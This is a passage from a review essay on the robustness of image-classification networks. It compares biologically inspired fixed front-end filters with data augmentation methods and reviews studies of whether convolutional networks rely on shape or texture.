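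The main tests concern segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person or another category. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over categories. Stracke and colleagues trained five networks on clear daytime scenes and tested them on a combined set of fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The right-hand column gives the best result from three versions of the preprocessing.

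| Network | Ordinary images | With preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 23.59% | 34.63% |
| UPerNet | 25.65% | 29.15% |
| SegFormer | 41.11% | 38.87% |
| Mask2Former | 42.05% | 46.83% |
| InternImage | 72.02% | 68.44% |

With the preprocessing, three of the five networks improved and two got worse, including InternImage, which was by far the best of the five. The preprocessing may compensate for weaknesses that a stronger network doesn't have. Some of the benefit comes from discarding colour. In a smaller DeepLabv3+, converting the images to grey alone raised the score in fog from 36.1% to 47.2%, and adding the contrast step lowered it to 44.9%.

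In an additional test on corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, the preprocessing improved accuracy on most corruptions, but not on impulse noise, pixelation or JPEG compression. VOneNet improved accuracy on all three. The difference makes sense for pixelation and JPEG, because the preprocessing subtracts a blurred copy of the image, which removes broad shading but keeps fine detail, including artefacts. I calculate from the filter's weights that it leaves 94% of the standard deviation of independent pixel noise, while the centre of EVNet's P-cell filter leaves about 27%. It is harder to explain why the preprocessing improved accuracy on Gaussian noise.

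#### ODF-Net

*ODF-NET* (Patel, Kaphle and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary first layer and adds a second stream beside it. This stream converts the image to grey and applies 16 fixed 3 × 3 edge filters, each with a different orientation. Each filter is a weighted sum of a horizontal and a vertical filter, $G_\theta=\cos\theta\,G_x+\sin\theta\,G_y$, so the 16 responses contain only two independent measurements at each position. The network takes the absolute value of each response, which makes light-to-dark and dark-to-light edges equivalent, and divides it by the average over the image.

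Trained layers then process these edge maps, alternating with a fixed smoothing step that moves each value towards those of its four neighbours. A single step reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to about 57% of its original value, and Patel and colleagues also intend it to reconnect broken contours. The two streams join just before the final classification.

Training used only clean images. With ResNet-18, average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 70.16% to 75.97%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. On corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, average accuracy rose from 45.62% to 47.94%. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was for frosted-glass blur, from 52.3% to 69.7%. Fog was again an exception. Accuracy on it fell from 75.6% to 72.0% with ResNet-18 and from 75.5% to 66.9% with ResNet-50.

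The fog result is surprising, because dividing by the image's average edge strength should cancel a uniform loss of contrast, and ODF-Net does improve accuracy on the reduced-contrast images. The benchmark's fog is patchy, though, so a single division can't correct the contrast everywhere. Patel and colleagues suggest that fog leaves local texture legible, so a shape-based stream has nothing to recover. That would explain the lack of a gain but not a loss of 4 to 9 points.

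Patel and colleagues acknowledge a larger flaw in the comparison. ODF-Net drops the last and largest stage of ResNet to make room for the edge stream, so it has 63% fewer weights than the standard ResNet-18. A smaller network might overfit the clean photographs less and therefore cope better with corrupted ones, even without the edge stream. Patel and colleagues didn't train the shortened network without that stream, so it is unknown how much of the 5.8-point gain on CIFAR-10 is due to the fixed filters.

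## The case for changing the training images instead

The end-to-end networks that did worse than networks with fixed filters on noisy images had mostly trained on clean photographs, so their results are poor evidence about what a first layer could learn. Data augmentation instead trains the network on altered copies of the photographs and leaves the first filters free to change. If this works well enough, there is little reason to copy those filters from the eye.

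### People and networks under the same noise

An early experiment made augmentation look unpromising. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested people and networks on the same altered photographs, in 16 categories such as dog, car and bottle. Participants sat in a dark room and saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a patterned mask to limit further processing. They then had a second and a half to click on a category. Three networks trained on ImageNet chose among the same 16 categories. For the noise test, Geirhos and colleagues turned the photographs grey, cut their contrast to 30% and added uniform noise with $w$ up to 0.9.

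People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed, but people did much better under uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering and rotation. With strong noise, one of the networks, ResNet-152, labelled almost every image "bottle", while people's answers stayed spread fairly evenly over the categories. Hardly anyone has practised recognising objects through uniform noise, so a visual system can evidently handle some corruptions it has never encountered.

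Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on altered photographs. A network trained on one alteration beat people on that alteration by a wide margin, so an ordinary convolutional network can learn to see through heavy noise. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on uniform noise, and the reverse was also true. Two further networks trained on a mixture of alterations that left out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. Their accuracy on the missing noise was only 11 to 14%. Chance was 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. (The study has no measurements of people on salt-and-pepper noise, though informal comparisons suggested that they find it about as hard as uniform noise.)

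A network that had learned to average over neighbouring pixels, as a large Gabor filter does, should have coped with both salt-and-pepper and uniform noise. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise may instead have learned to detect the altered pixels and ignore them. At 30% contrast, the altered pixels are exactly 0 or 1, while every other pixel has a value between 0.35 and 0.65. Ignoring altered pixels does not help against uniform noise, which would explain why this network failed on it, but not why the network trained on uniform noise failed on salt-and-pepper noise.

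### Tuning the strength of the noise

Another group at the University of Tübingen later obtained the transfer that had failed in 2018. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) continued training a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. They added Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch and left the other half clean. They also tuned the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ and found that about 0.5 worked best.

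Adding Gaussian noise to the training images raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4% and barely changed accuracy on clean images (76.1% to 75.9%). Accuracy on impulse noise, the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 24% to 57%, even though the added training noise was all Gaussian.

Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 study used far heavier noise. The reduced contrast contributes a lot to this, because it lowers the standard deviation of a typical photograph's pixel values from about 0.25 to 0.075 at 30% contrast. Uniform noise with $w=0.35$ has a standard deviation of 0.20, which is 2.7 times the picture's, and with $w=0.9$ the ratio is nearly 7 before clipping. By comparison, the ratio is 2 for the tuned Gaussian noise and about 1.5 for the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, with $\sigma=0.38$. Starting from a trained network also gave better results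 than training from scratch with noise. The 2018 result therefore holds for very heavy noise, but it doesn't show that noise training fails in general.

Rusak and colleagues went on to let a second, small network choose the noise. This generator turns a random draw at each pixel into a new noise value, and its training rewards it for causing errors. The classifier trains against it:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{n\sim p_\phi}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+n),\,y)\big],\qquad \lVert n\rVert_2=\epsilon.$$

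Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $p_\phi$ the generator's noise distribution and $\epsilon$ the fixed overall strength of the noise. The generator doesn't receive the image, as an ordinary adversarial attack would, so it has to produce noise that is harmful on average. Some training images get noise from earlier generators so that the classifier stays robust to it. One version of the generator produces noise independently for each pixel, while another can link the noise within 3 × 3 patches, which makes it look a little like snow.

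The best results came from adding stylised images to the training set. These are copies of the training photographs that a program has redrawn in the style of another picture, which replaces the texture but keeps the shapes.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| With stylised images | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
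| With Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.5$ | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| With adversarial noise, independent pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| With adversarial noise, linked pixels | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| With linked adversarial noise and stylised images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

The last column is the fairer test, because Gaussian noise is itself one of the ImageNet-C corruptions. Gaussian noise training still gained 4.8 points there, but accuracy on fog fell from 46% to 44% and accuracy on low contrast stayed at 39%. The combination in the bottom row raised these to 55% and 49%. However, Rusak and colleagues chose the best $\sigma$ by its score on ImageNet-C, so the test had some influence on the training.

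Ordinary adversarial training instead lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%, and on foggy images from 45.8% to 5.8%. Whether training on difficult images improves robustness therefore depends heavily on what makes them difficult.

### Gains on noise without any noise in training

AugMix, a method by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, improves accuracy on noisy images without adding noise to the training set. It works as follows:

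1. Pick one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the photograph or reducing its number of brightness levels, and apply them in sequence.
2. Do this three times to get three altered copies, $c_1(x)$, $c_2(x)$ and $c_3(x)$.
3. Average the copies with random weights $w_i$, then blend the result with the original in a random proportion $m$:

$$x_{\text{aug}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x).$$

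The blending allows a lot of variety without taking the image too far from the original. AugMix also adds a term to the loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the category probabilities the network gives to the original and to two altered versions. This term is zero when the three sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they diverge.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues removed every operation that overlapped with an ImageNet-C corruption, including changes to contrast and brightness. When Rusak and colleagues tested the trained network, it scored 48.3% on ImageNet-C, with 41% accuracy on Gaussian noise and 38% on impulse noise, compared with 29% and 24% for the standard network. Accuracy on clean images rose to 77.5%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, random operations alone cut one network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%, mixing lowered it further to 13.1%, and the extra loss term to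 11.2%.

Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, kept the mixing but replaced the list of operations with three broad families of random distortion:

- Filtering: $x*(\delta+\omega')$, where $\delta$ leaves the image as it is and $\omega'$ is a small filter with random weights.
- Warping: $x(r+\tau'(r))$, where a smooth random field $\tau'$ shifts each position $r$ a little.
- Colour: $x+\sum_n\beta_n\sin(\pi n x)$, where the random numbers $\beta_n$ set the strength of each wave.

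Within each family, the distortions are as random as possible for a set strength and smoothness. Modas and colleagues chose the strengths by eye, so that people could still recognise the objects. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored 55.0% on ImageNet-C, up from 38.1%, and its clean accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.0%.

To find out what each family contributes, they trained a ResNet-18 on 100 of the ImageNet categories with different sets of distortions.

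| Distortions in training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 48.6% | 54.8% | 62.6% |
| Filtering | 60.7% | 55.4% | 66.6% | 72.9% |
| Warping | 30.1% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Colour | 67.4% | 52.6% | 54.4% | 67.1% |
| All three | 78.8% | 58.3% | 66.0% | 74.8% |

Training with all three image changes improved accuracy on weather-corrupted images by 11 points, whereas VOneNet and EVNet lost accuracy on them. More surprisingly, the colour distortion alone added 40 points on noisy images.

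This is probably because PRIME's formula uses values of $n$ up to about 500. At $n=200$, two pixels that differ by a single brightness step out of 255 are 141 degrees apart on the sine wave, so they can receive quite different changes. A smooth patch of sky, whose pixels differ by a step or two, therefore becomes grainy. Modas and colleagues show examples in which the mixed colour distortions closely resemble the noise in ImageNet-C.

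Modas and colleagues also measured how closely the training images resembled the test corruptions. For each of 1,000 photographs they made 100 augmented versions, then used another network's internal representation to find the version closest to each corruption. The average distance was 0.0254 for the unaltered photographs, 0.0175 for AugMix and 0.0077 for PRIME, and accuracy on ImageNet-C rose as the distance fell. This supports the view that training images determine robustness, but it also makes the results weaker evidence of generalisation, because PRIME copes with noise partly by training on images that contain something very like it. Modas and colleagues cite other work in which augmentation methods did worse on corruptions that look unlike those in ImageNet-C.

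### Blur and the visual diet of an infant

A simple way to imitate a low-pass front end is to blur the training images. Infants see blurred images too, because their vision is poor at first and takes years to mature. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on photographs altered to follow this development from birth to the age of 25. In their main version, each pass through the training set stands for two months of life. Three properties of the images change with age:

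- Sharpness: a Gaussian blur weakens as acuity improves. On a 224-pixel image, their formula gives a $\sigma$ of about 9 pixels for an acuity of 20/600, which is very poor sight, and 0.3 pixels for normal adult sight.
- Colour: the image is a blend of its grey and full-colour versions, with more colour as age increases.
- Contrast sensitivity: a program splits the image into its spatial frequencies and deletes every component whose power is below a threshold.

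With age $t$ in months, the threshold is

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)},$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the power of the image's strongest component, $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. At birth, the program deletes components with less than roughly a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power, and the limit then falls. Most fine detail in photographs is weak and disappears. But a strong edge can survive, which makes this different from blurring.

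All test images were sharp and in full colour. Lu and colleagues report that the diet roughly doubled a ResNet-50's accuracy under severe noise, blur and weather effects. It also raised shape bias, the share of answers that match the shape when an image combines one object's shape with another's texture. On ecoset, a large photograph collection, shape bias rose from 0.34 to 0.83, while clean accuracy fell by 4.3 points. A milder schedule raised shape bias to 0.70 and clean accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%.

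Blur contributed little of this. Blur alone raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41, whereas the contrast threshold alone raised it to 0.73 and all three changes together raised it to 0.85. Blur training helped with some blurred images and with JPEG compression, but it was largely ineffective against noise, whereas a fixed low-pass filter works well. This is presumably because a fixed filter also blurs test images, which removes noise before it reaches the trained layers. Blurred training photographs contain almost no high frequencies, so they do not train the network to reduce its response to them, and noise in a sharp test image passes into the later layers.

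When Lu and colleagues shuffled the order of the ages during training, the network gave fewer shape answers than it did with the natural order. Most of these comparisons used one training run per condition, but shape bias also rose in eight other architectures and with two other training sets.

The study's closest equivalent to a shape-only test is IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the parts of a scene are arranged to form the shape of an object. The standard ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of them. A network trained on the version of the diet that most favours shape over clean accuracy named it in 36.2%, compared with 14.3% for a network trained on stylised images. This is good evidence that training can make a network use larger structures. However, the pictures are full of texture and colour, so we can't infer from these results how the network would do on a bare contour.

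*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) uses a similar progression, from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, to train networks on unlabelled videos of objects. It reports that each part of the progression improves robustness to corruptions on its own, as does the whole progression.

### Asking for shape in the loss

Changing the loss is another way to discourage a network from using texture. Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, tried two extra terms with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The first penalises the early layers for responding differently to an image $x$ and a blurred copy $x'$:

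$$\ell_{\text{total}}=\ell+\lambda\,\big\lVert w*x-w*x'\big\rVert^2,$$

where $w$ is a filter and $\lambda=0.2$. The second, a contrastive term, pulls together the network's representations of images in the same category and pushes other categories apart. They compared both with a push-pull layer, which changes the architecture instead.

| Network | Clean | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
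| Standard | 84.8% | 68.3% | 51.5% | 70.9% | 70.8% |
| Blur penalty | 84.2% | 68.6% | 49.6% | 72.8% | 68.8% |
| Contrastive term | 86.2% | 69.1% | 51.1% | 71.7% | 71.4% |
| Push-pull layer | 82.6% | 70.3% | 65.5% | 70.9% | 64.9% |

Neither extra term helped with noise, while the push-pull layer gained 14 points. The penalty probably failed because it equals $\lVert w*(x-x')\rVert^2$, and $x-x'$ is the fine detail of a clean photograph, which is weak at the highest frequencies. A filter can therefore respond strongly to those frequencies with almost no penalty. Noise is as strong there as at other frequencies, so the filter passes it on. Ranabhat and colleagues did not measure shape bias or test on drawings, so it is unclear whether either term made the network use shape.

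Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, had more success with a teacher network. The teacher had learned from event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. An event camera records only changes in brightness, so it mainly picks up edges. They then trained a ResNet-34 on the ordinary photographs, both to give the correct label and to match the teacher's category probabilities.

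Changing the training images lowered the network's clean accuracy from 73.9% to 69.7% but raised its accuracy on grey images from 62.4% to 64.6%. The network also became more resistant to high-frequency noise, and its shape bias increased. Tests on images stripped of colour and texture also suggested that it relied more on shape. On heavily pixelated images, though, it kept less of its clean accuracy than the standard network did.

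A second student was trained only on the teacher's outputs and reached only 53.5% on clean photographs. Its first-layer filters became smoother, and some began to resemble Gabor filters. Training can therefore move an unconstrained first layer towards the kind of filter that others fix by hand. But here the teacher's camera had already done much of the edge detection, similar to what a fixed filter would do.

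### Fixed filters and augmentation on ImageNet-C

On ImageNet-C, augmentation works much better than built-in early filters. All networks below are versions of ResNet-50, and the brackets give the change from the standard network in the same study. The PRIME result comes from Piper and colleagues, who trained their own network with the method and got a slightly lower score than Modas and colleagues did.

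| Method | Clean | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| VOneNet | 71.7% (−3.9) | 40.0% (+1.2) |
| EVNet | 70.4% (−5.0) | 41.9% (+2.8) |
| Linked adversarial noise and stylised images | 74.1% (−2.0) | 52.6% (+13.4) |
| PRIME | 76.0% (+0.6) | 52.6% (+13.5) |

At least on this benchmark, a network trained to cope with noise generalises to other corruptions better than one with biological filters. The noise tests arguably favour the augmented networks, which trained on similar images, whereas VOneNet's filters come from measurements of monkeys. But leaving out the three noise types makes the filters look worse. From the averages that Piper and colleagues report, accuracy on the other 12 corruptions works out at 41.2% for the standard network, 41.5% for their version of VOneNet and 42.5% for EVNet. Gaussian noise training, which includes no blur, weather or digital effects, raised accuracy on the same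 12 by 4.8 points.

The comparison is less complete for drawings. Piper and colleagues averaged accuracy over ImageNet-Cartoon, ImageNet-Drawing, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and a set of stylised photographs. PRIME raised this average from 33.3% to 42.8%, and EVNet raised it to 38.1%. The average doesn't separate real sketches from filtered photographs, the distinction that mattered most for EVNet. None of the augmentation studies used CIFAR-10G, so their results can't be compared directly with the Bristol group's gains of 20 to 35 points on silhouettes, contours and line drawings. PRIME or noise training might match those gains too, but the results on corrupted photographs don't show whether they would.

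### Do the two approaches add up?

Piper and colleagues argue that filters and augmentation are complementary. They tested this by training VOneNet and EVNet with PRIME.

| Network | Clean | Adversarial | ImageNet-C | Five sets of renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 8.3% | 39.1% | 33.3% |
| EVNet | 70.4% | 28.3% | 41.9% | 38.1% |
| ResNet-50 with PRIME | 76.0% | 14.3% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
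| VOneNet with PRIME | 74.0% | 28.7% | 53.4% | 44.3% |
| EVNet with PRIME | 72.0% | 30.7% | 53.2% | 44.2% |

Adding EVNet's front end to PRIME raises scores by 0.6 points on corruptions, 1.4 on renditions and 16.4 on adversarial images, but lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. Piper and colleagues report a gain of 6.2 points on their combined score, but about 5.5 of those points come from adversarial images.

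If the two methods worked independently, the front end would add as much accuracy with PRIME as without it. Without PRIME it adds 2.8 points on corruptions and 4.8 on renditions, so the combined network would reach about 55.4% and 47.6%, but it falls short of both. Training with PRIME apparently already provides most of what the front end contributes on these images. On adversarial images, however, more than four-fifths of the front end's gain remains when PRIME is used.

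VOneNet with PRIME does as well as EVNet with PRIME on corruptions and renditions, and it loses half as much accuracy on clean images. EVNet's added model of the retina and thalamus therefore brings no benefit on corruptions and renditions once the training images are varied enough.

DeepAugment, a second augmentation method, adds far more to PRIME than either front end does. It distorts training photographs by passing them through image-processing networks with altered weights. When Modas and colleagues combined it with PRIME, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 55.0% to 59.9%, but clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

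## The case that networks fail to perceive whole shapes

Fixed filters and augmented photographs both change which local features a network responds to, but some psychologists think that networks differ from people mainly in how they use whole shapes. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, argue that networks trained on photographs use short pieces of an object's contour but not the way the pieces fit together. If they are right, a better edge filter would give the later layers cleaner pieces, but the network still wouldn't use their arrangement.

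### Pieces and their arrangement

The claw of a hammer is a local shape because a few nearby edges are enough to define it. The hammer's global shape includes the claw's position at one end of a long, straight handle.

A network that ignored arrangement completely could still classify photographs well. BagNets, a variant of ResNet-50 by Brendel and Bethge, demonstrate this. No unit in a BagNet takes input from more than a small patch of the picture, and the score for category $c$ is an average over the patches:

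$$s_c(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}h_c(x_p).$$

Here $x_p$ is one of the $P$ patches and $h_c$ measures the evidence for category $c$ in it. Swapping two patches only reorders the terms of the sum, so the score doesn't change. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that a BagNet with 33 × 33 patches has the right category among its top five answers for 86.4% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. With 9 × 9 patches, the BagNet still reaches 70.0%. Ordinary training on photographs therefore does little to reward a network for using the arrangement of patches.

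A fixed Gabor layer in front of $h_c$ would change the description of each patch, but the sum would still not depend on where the patches are. Ordinary convolutional networks don't have this limitation because their late units cover most or all of the picture. Such a unit could in principle respond only to a claw at the end of a handle. Baker and colleagues make a claim about what networks learn from photographs, not about what the architecture can represent. They leave open whether other training could teach networks global shape, though they suspect it could not.

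### Accuracy on silhouettes, outlines and drawings

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had earlier reached a more favourable view, concluding in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* that networks learn abstract representations of shape. They converted coloured drawings of 61 everyday objects to greyscale and then to silhouettes. Three networks trained on photographs named 80 to 90% of the coloured drawings correctly. Their accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on the grey versions and another 30 on the silhouettes. People, who saw each picture for a tenth of a second, also did considerably worse on silhouettes, and the networks tended to succeed on the silhouettes that people found easy.

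They also tested nine invented shapes, each of which was tall, square or wide and also spiky, smooth or blocky. People grouped them as spiky, smooth or blocky, and so did the top layers of the networks. But this grouping relies on a property of short stretches of contour rather than on height relative to width, which is a property of the whole object. The result therefore fits the view that networks use local pieces at least as well as the view that they use whole shapes.

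Baker and colleagues showed 40 black silhouettes to VGG-19. The network's top prediction was correct for 12 of them, and the correct label was in its top five for 20. For 40 outline drawings, its top prediction was never correct, and the correct label was in its top five only twice. People named all the objects easily. "Envelope" was in the network's top five for 19 of the outlines, probably because photographs of white envelopes also show thin dark lines on a white background.

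In *From photos to sketches* (Singer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2022), a professional artist drew 42 objects twice, once as a careful line drawing and once as a simplified sketch with distorted proportions. VGG-16 recognised 79% of photographs of the same objects, 14% of the drawings and 2% of the sketches. People recognised 97%, 96% and 90%, respectively.

| Study | Images | Network | First answer right | Right answer in first five |
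|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubilius and colleagues | 61 silhouettes | Three networks | about 40% | – |
| Baker and colleagues | 40 silhouettes | VGG-19 | 30% | 50% |
| Baker and colleagues | 40 outlines | VGG-19 | 0% | 5% |
| Singer and colleagues | 42 line drawings | VGG-16 | 14% | – |
| Singer and colleagues | 42 sketches | VGG-16 | 2% | – |

The two figures for silhouettes, 40% and 30%, are roughly consistent, because with so few images each has a standard error of six or seven points. The scoring rules also matter. Accepting a correct label anywhere in the first five answers raises the 30% to 50%. Singer and colleagues accepted any dog breed as correct for "dog", while Kubilius and colleagues required the exact label.

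The style of the image makes a much larger difference. When Baker and colleagues turned their 40 silhouettes into outlines of the same objects, the number for which VGG-19 had the right label in its top five fell from 20 to 3. The inside of an outline looks the same as the outside, and nothing in the network marks the line as the edge of the area it encloses. Answers such as "hook" and "safety pin" suggest that the network often treats the line itself as the object. The network also did worse when the silhouettes were not black, with the right label in its top five for only 9 red ones and 7 white ones on black. Black silhouettes may be more familiar because ImageNet contains backlit objects that look nearly black. The choice of objects also affects the score, because the network did better on tools and other artefacts (13 of 20) than on animals (7 of 20).

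Early filters could reduce some of these losses. The Bristol group's two-stage front end, for example, can cancel the effect of swapping black and white. It also responds mainly along the boundary, so the later layers receive more similar inputs from a silhouette and an outline. This may explain part of the group's gain on CIFAR-10G. Neither effect requires the network to use the arrangement of a shape's parts.

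### Rearranged parts and serrated edges

Baker and colleagues suspected from the network's mistakes that it was matching pieces of contour. One silhouette showed a bear with its curves simplified to straight segments. People recognised it at once, but VGG-19 labelled it "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which are objects with straight edges but not the shape of a bear.

To test this idea, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes whose correct label was among VGG-19's top five answers: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They rearranged the parts in one version, which kept most of the local curves but destroyed the overall shape. Another version kept the overall shape but had a sawtooth edge. Ten people saw each version for one second and wrote down what it was.

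| | Parts rearranged | Edge serrated |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, right label in first five | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| People, right name | 23% | 92% |

People and the network show opposite patterns, but the comparison is looser than the table suggests, and six images is a very small sample. VGG-19 has to rank 1,000 labels, with no option for "none of these", while people could write whatever they liked and remarked that the rearranged objects weren't real examples. A person who had to choose five labels for a scrambled camel might well include "camel". Rearrangement also affected the network's output, which on average gave the right label more than twice as much probability when the object was intact.

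An early filter would also affect the two alterations differently. If the teeth of the serrated edge are only a few pixels apart, a coarse Gabor filter will mostly smooth them away, and the network may recognise the hammer again. But large rearranged parts pass through the same filter almost unchanged. A fixed early filter could therefore make a network's results on serrated shapes more like people's without making it any more sensitive to arrangement. Testing the Bristol networks on both kinds of image would show whether this happens.

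Nicholas Baker continued this work with James Elder, a vision researcher at York University in Toronto. York University (2022) describes their images as "Frankensteins", objects taken apart and put back together wrongly. These confused people but not the networks. Baker and Elder also tried networks whose training and architecture were meant to be more brain-like. According to SciTechDaily, these changes didn't make the networks sensitive to the arrangement of parts, and none of the networks accurately predicted people's answers on individual trials. Elder speculates that networks would need training on tasks beyond naming categories.

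A Frankenstein has no correct answer, so it's hard to say how a network should respond. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using pairs of pictures that contain the same pieces, arranged to form different objects. A network that ignores arrangement can't get both right. As the title indicates, vision models differ in this ability, so the failures of VGG-19 may not apply to every network.

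Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026), in *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, compared people and networks on three-dimensional objects made of scattered points, varying local structure and the configuration of the parts separately. They attribute human-like processing to hierarchical abstraction, in which a network combines small groups of points into progressively larger structures throughout its layers, not just in the early ones.

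### Where a network loses the drawing

Singer and colleagues looked for the stage at which VGG-16 fails. For each layer, they measured how much its responses differed between each pair of the 42 objects, first using the photographs and then the drawings, which gave two lists of 861 differences. A high correlation between the lists means that the layer represents the relations among the objects similarly in both styles.

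The correlation rose up to the fourth of the network's five pooling stages, then fell sharply. A copy of VGG-16 with random weights showed a similar rise but no sharp fall. Training on photographs therefore seems to make the later layers represent photographs and drawings differently.

Singer and colleagues then kept the first ten convolutional layers unchanged and retrained the rest on ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy on the artist's drawings rose from 14% to 79%, about the same as the original network's accuracy on photographs. The first filters that VGG-16 had learned from photographs were evidently good enough for line drawings. This counts against the view that the first filters are the main problem, although the experiment doesn't show that a network can generalise to drawings without training on any.

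Accuracy on the simplified sketches rose only from 2% to 21%. ImageNet-Sketch consists mostly of detailed drawings, so the network may have been trained on too few rough ones. Singer and colleagues also suggest that recognizing very abstract sketches may require some form of global shape processing that such networks lack.

### Texture against shape

Geirhos and colleagues proposed instead that networks do poorly on drawings because they classify mainly by surface texture. They too found that networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on line images made by an edge detector. But they noted that such images differ from photographs in many ways at once, so they devised a test with more natural-looking pictures.

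The test uses 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. A program called style transfer combines one of each. It describes the texture by how strongly pairs of filters in a trained network respond together:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p),$$

where $F_i(p)$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $p$. Summing over all positions discards the information about where each pattern occurred. The program adjusts a new image until these sums match the texture picture's, while keeping other responses close to those for the object picture. The result might be a cat with elephant skin.

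Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such images, five for each combination of 16 shape categories and 16 texture categories. In 80 of them the two categories are the same, so there is no conflict, and the analysis leaves those out. With $n_s$ shape answers and $n_t$ texture answers, the score is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

Ten people saw the images briefly and chose one of the 16 categories for each. They were told there was no right answer. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another group, told to choose the texture, still gave many shape answers.

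Training on stylised photographs raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so the preference for texture comes from the training images and not from the architecture alone. Classifying stylised images also seems to require using larger structures. After training on these images, a BagNet with 9 × 9 patches had a top-five accuracy of only 10.0% on them, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50.

Geirhos and colleagues and Baker and colleagues agree that networks neglect global shape, but they make different predictions about silhouettes filled with another object's texture. If texture dominates, networks should usually label these images by texture. Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 on 40 such images, and its top label matched the shape for 5, the texture for 4 and neither for the other 31. It gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's for 23 of the 40, a much weaker preference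 for texture than in the style-transfer test.

One likely reason is that style transfer covers the background with texture as well as the object. Geirhos and colleagues filled only the silhouette with texture in a control experiment, and the networks' texture bias was less pronounced there too.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. One is the spread of texture into the background. Another is that the "texture" pictures contain local shapes, such as the outlines of individual bottles. The third is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

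Burgert and colleagues also argue that a network can favor one cue over another when the two conflict, even if it doesn't need the favored cue. They therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the squares. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from a list of names instead of icons.

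The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |

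A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with the texture smoothed, but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. A modern training recipe, with stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, raised the figure for the finer shuffle to 62% without changing the architecture, so the weakness can't be inherent in the architecture. But EfficientNet kept only 24% despite a modern recipe, so training isn't the whole explanation.

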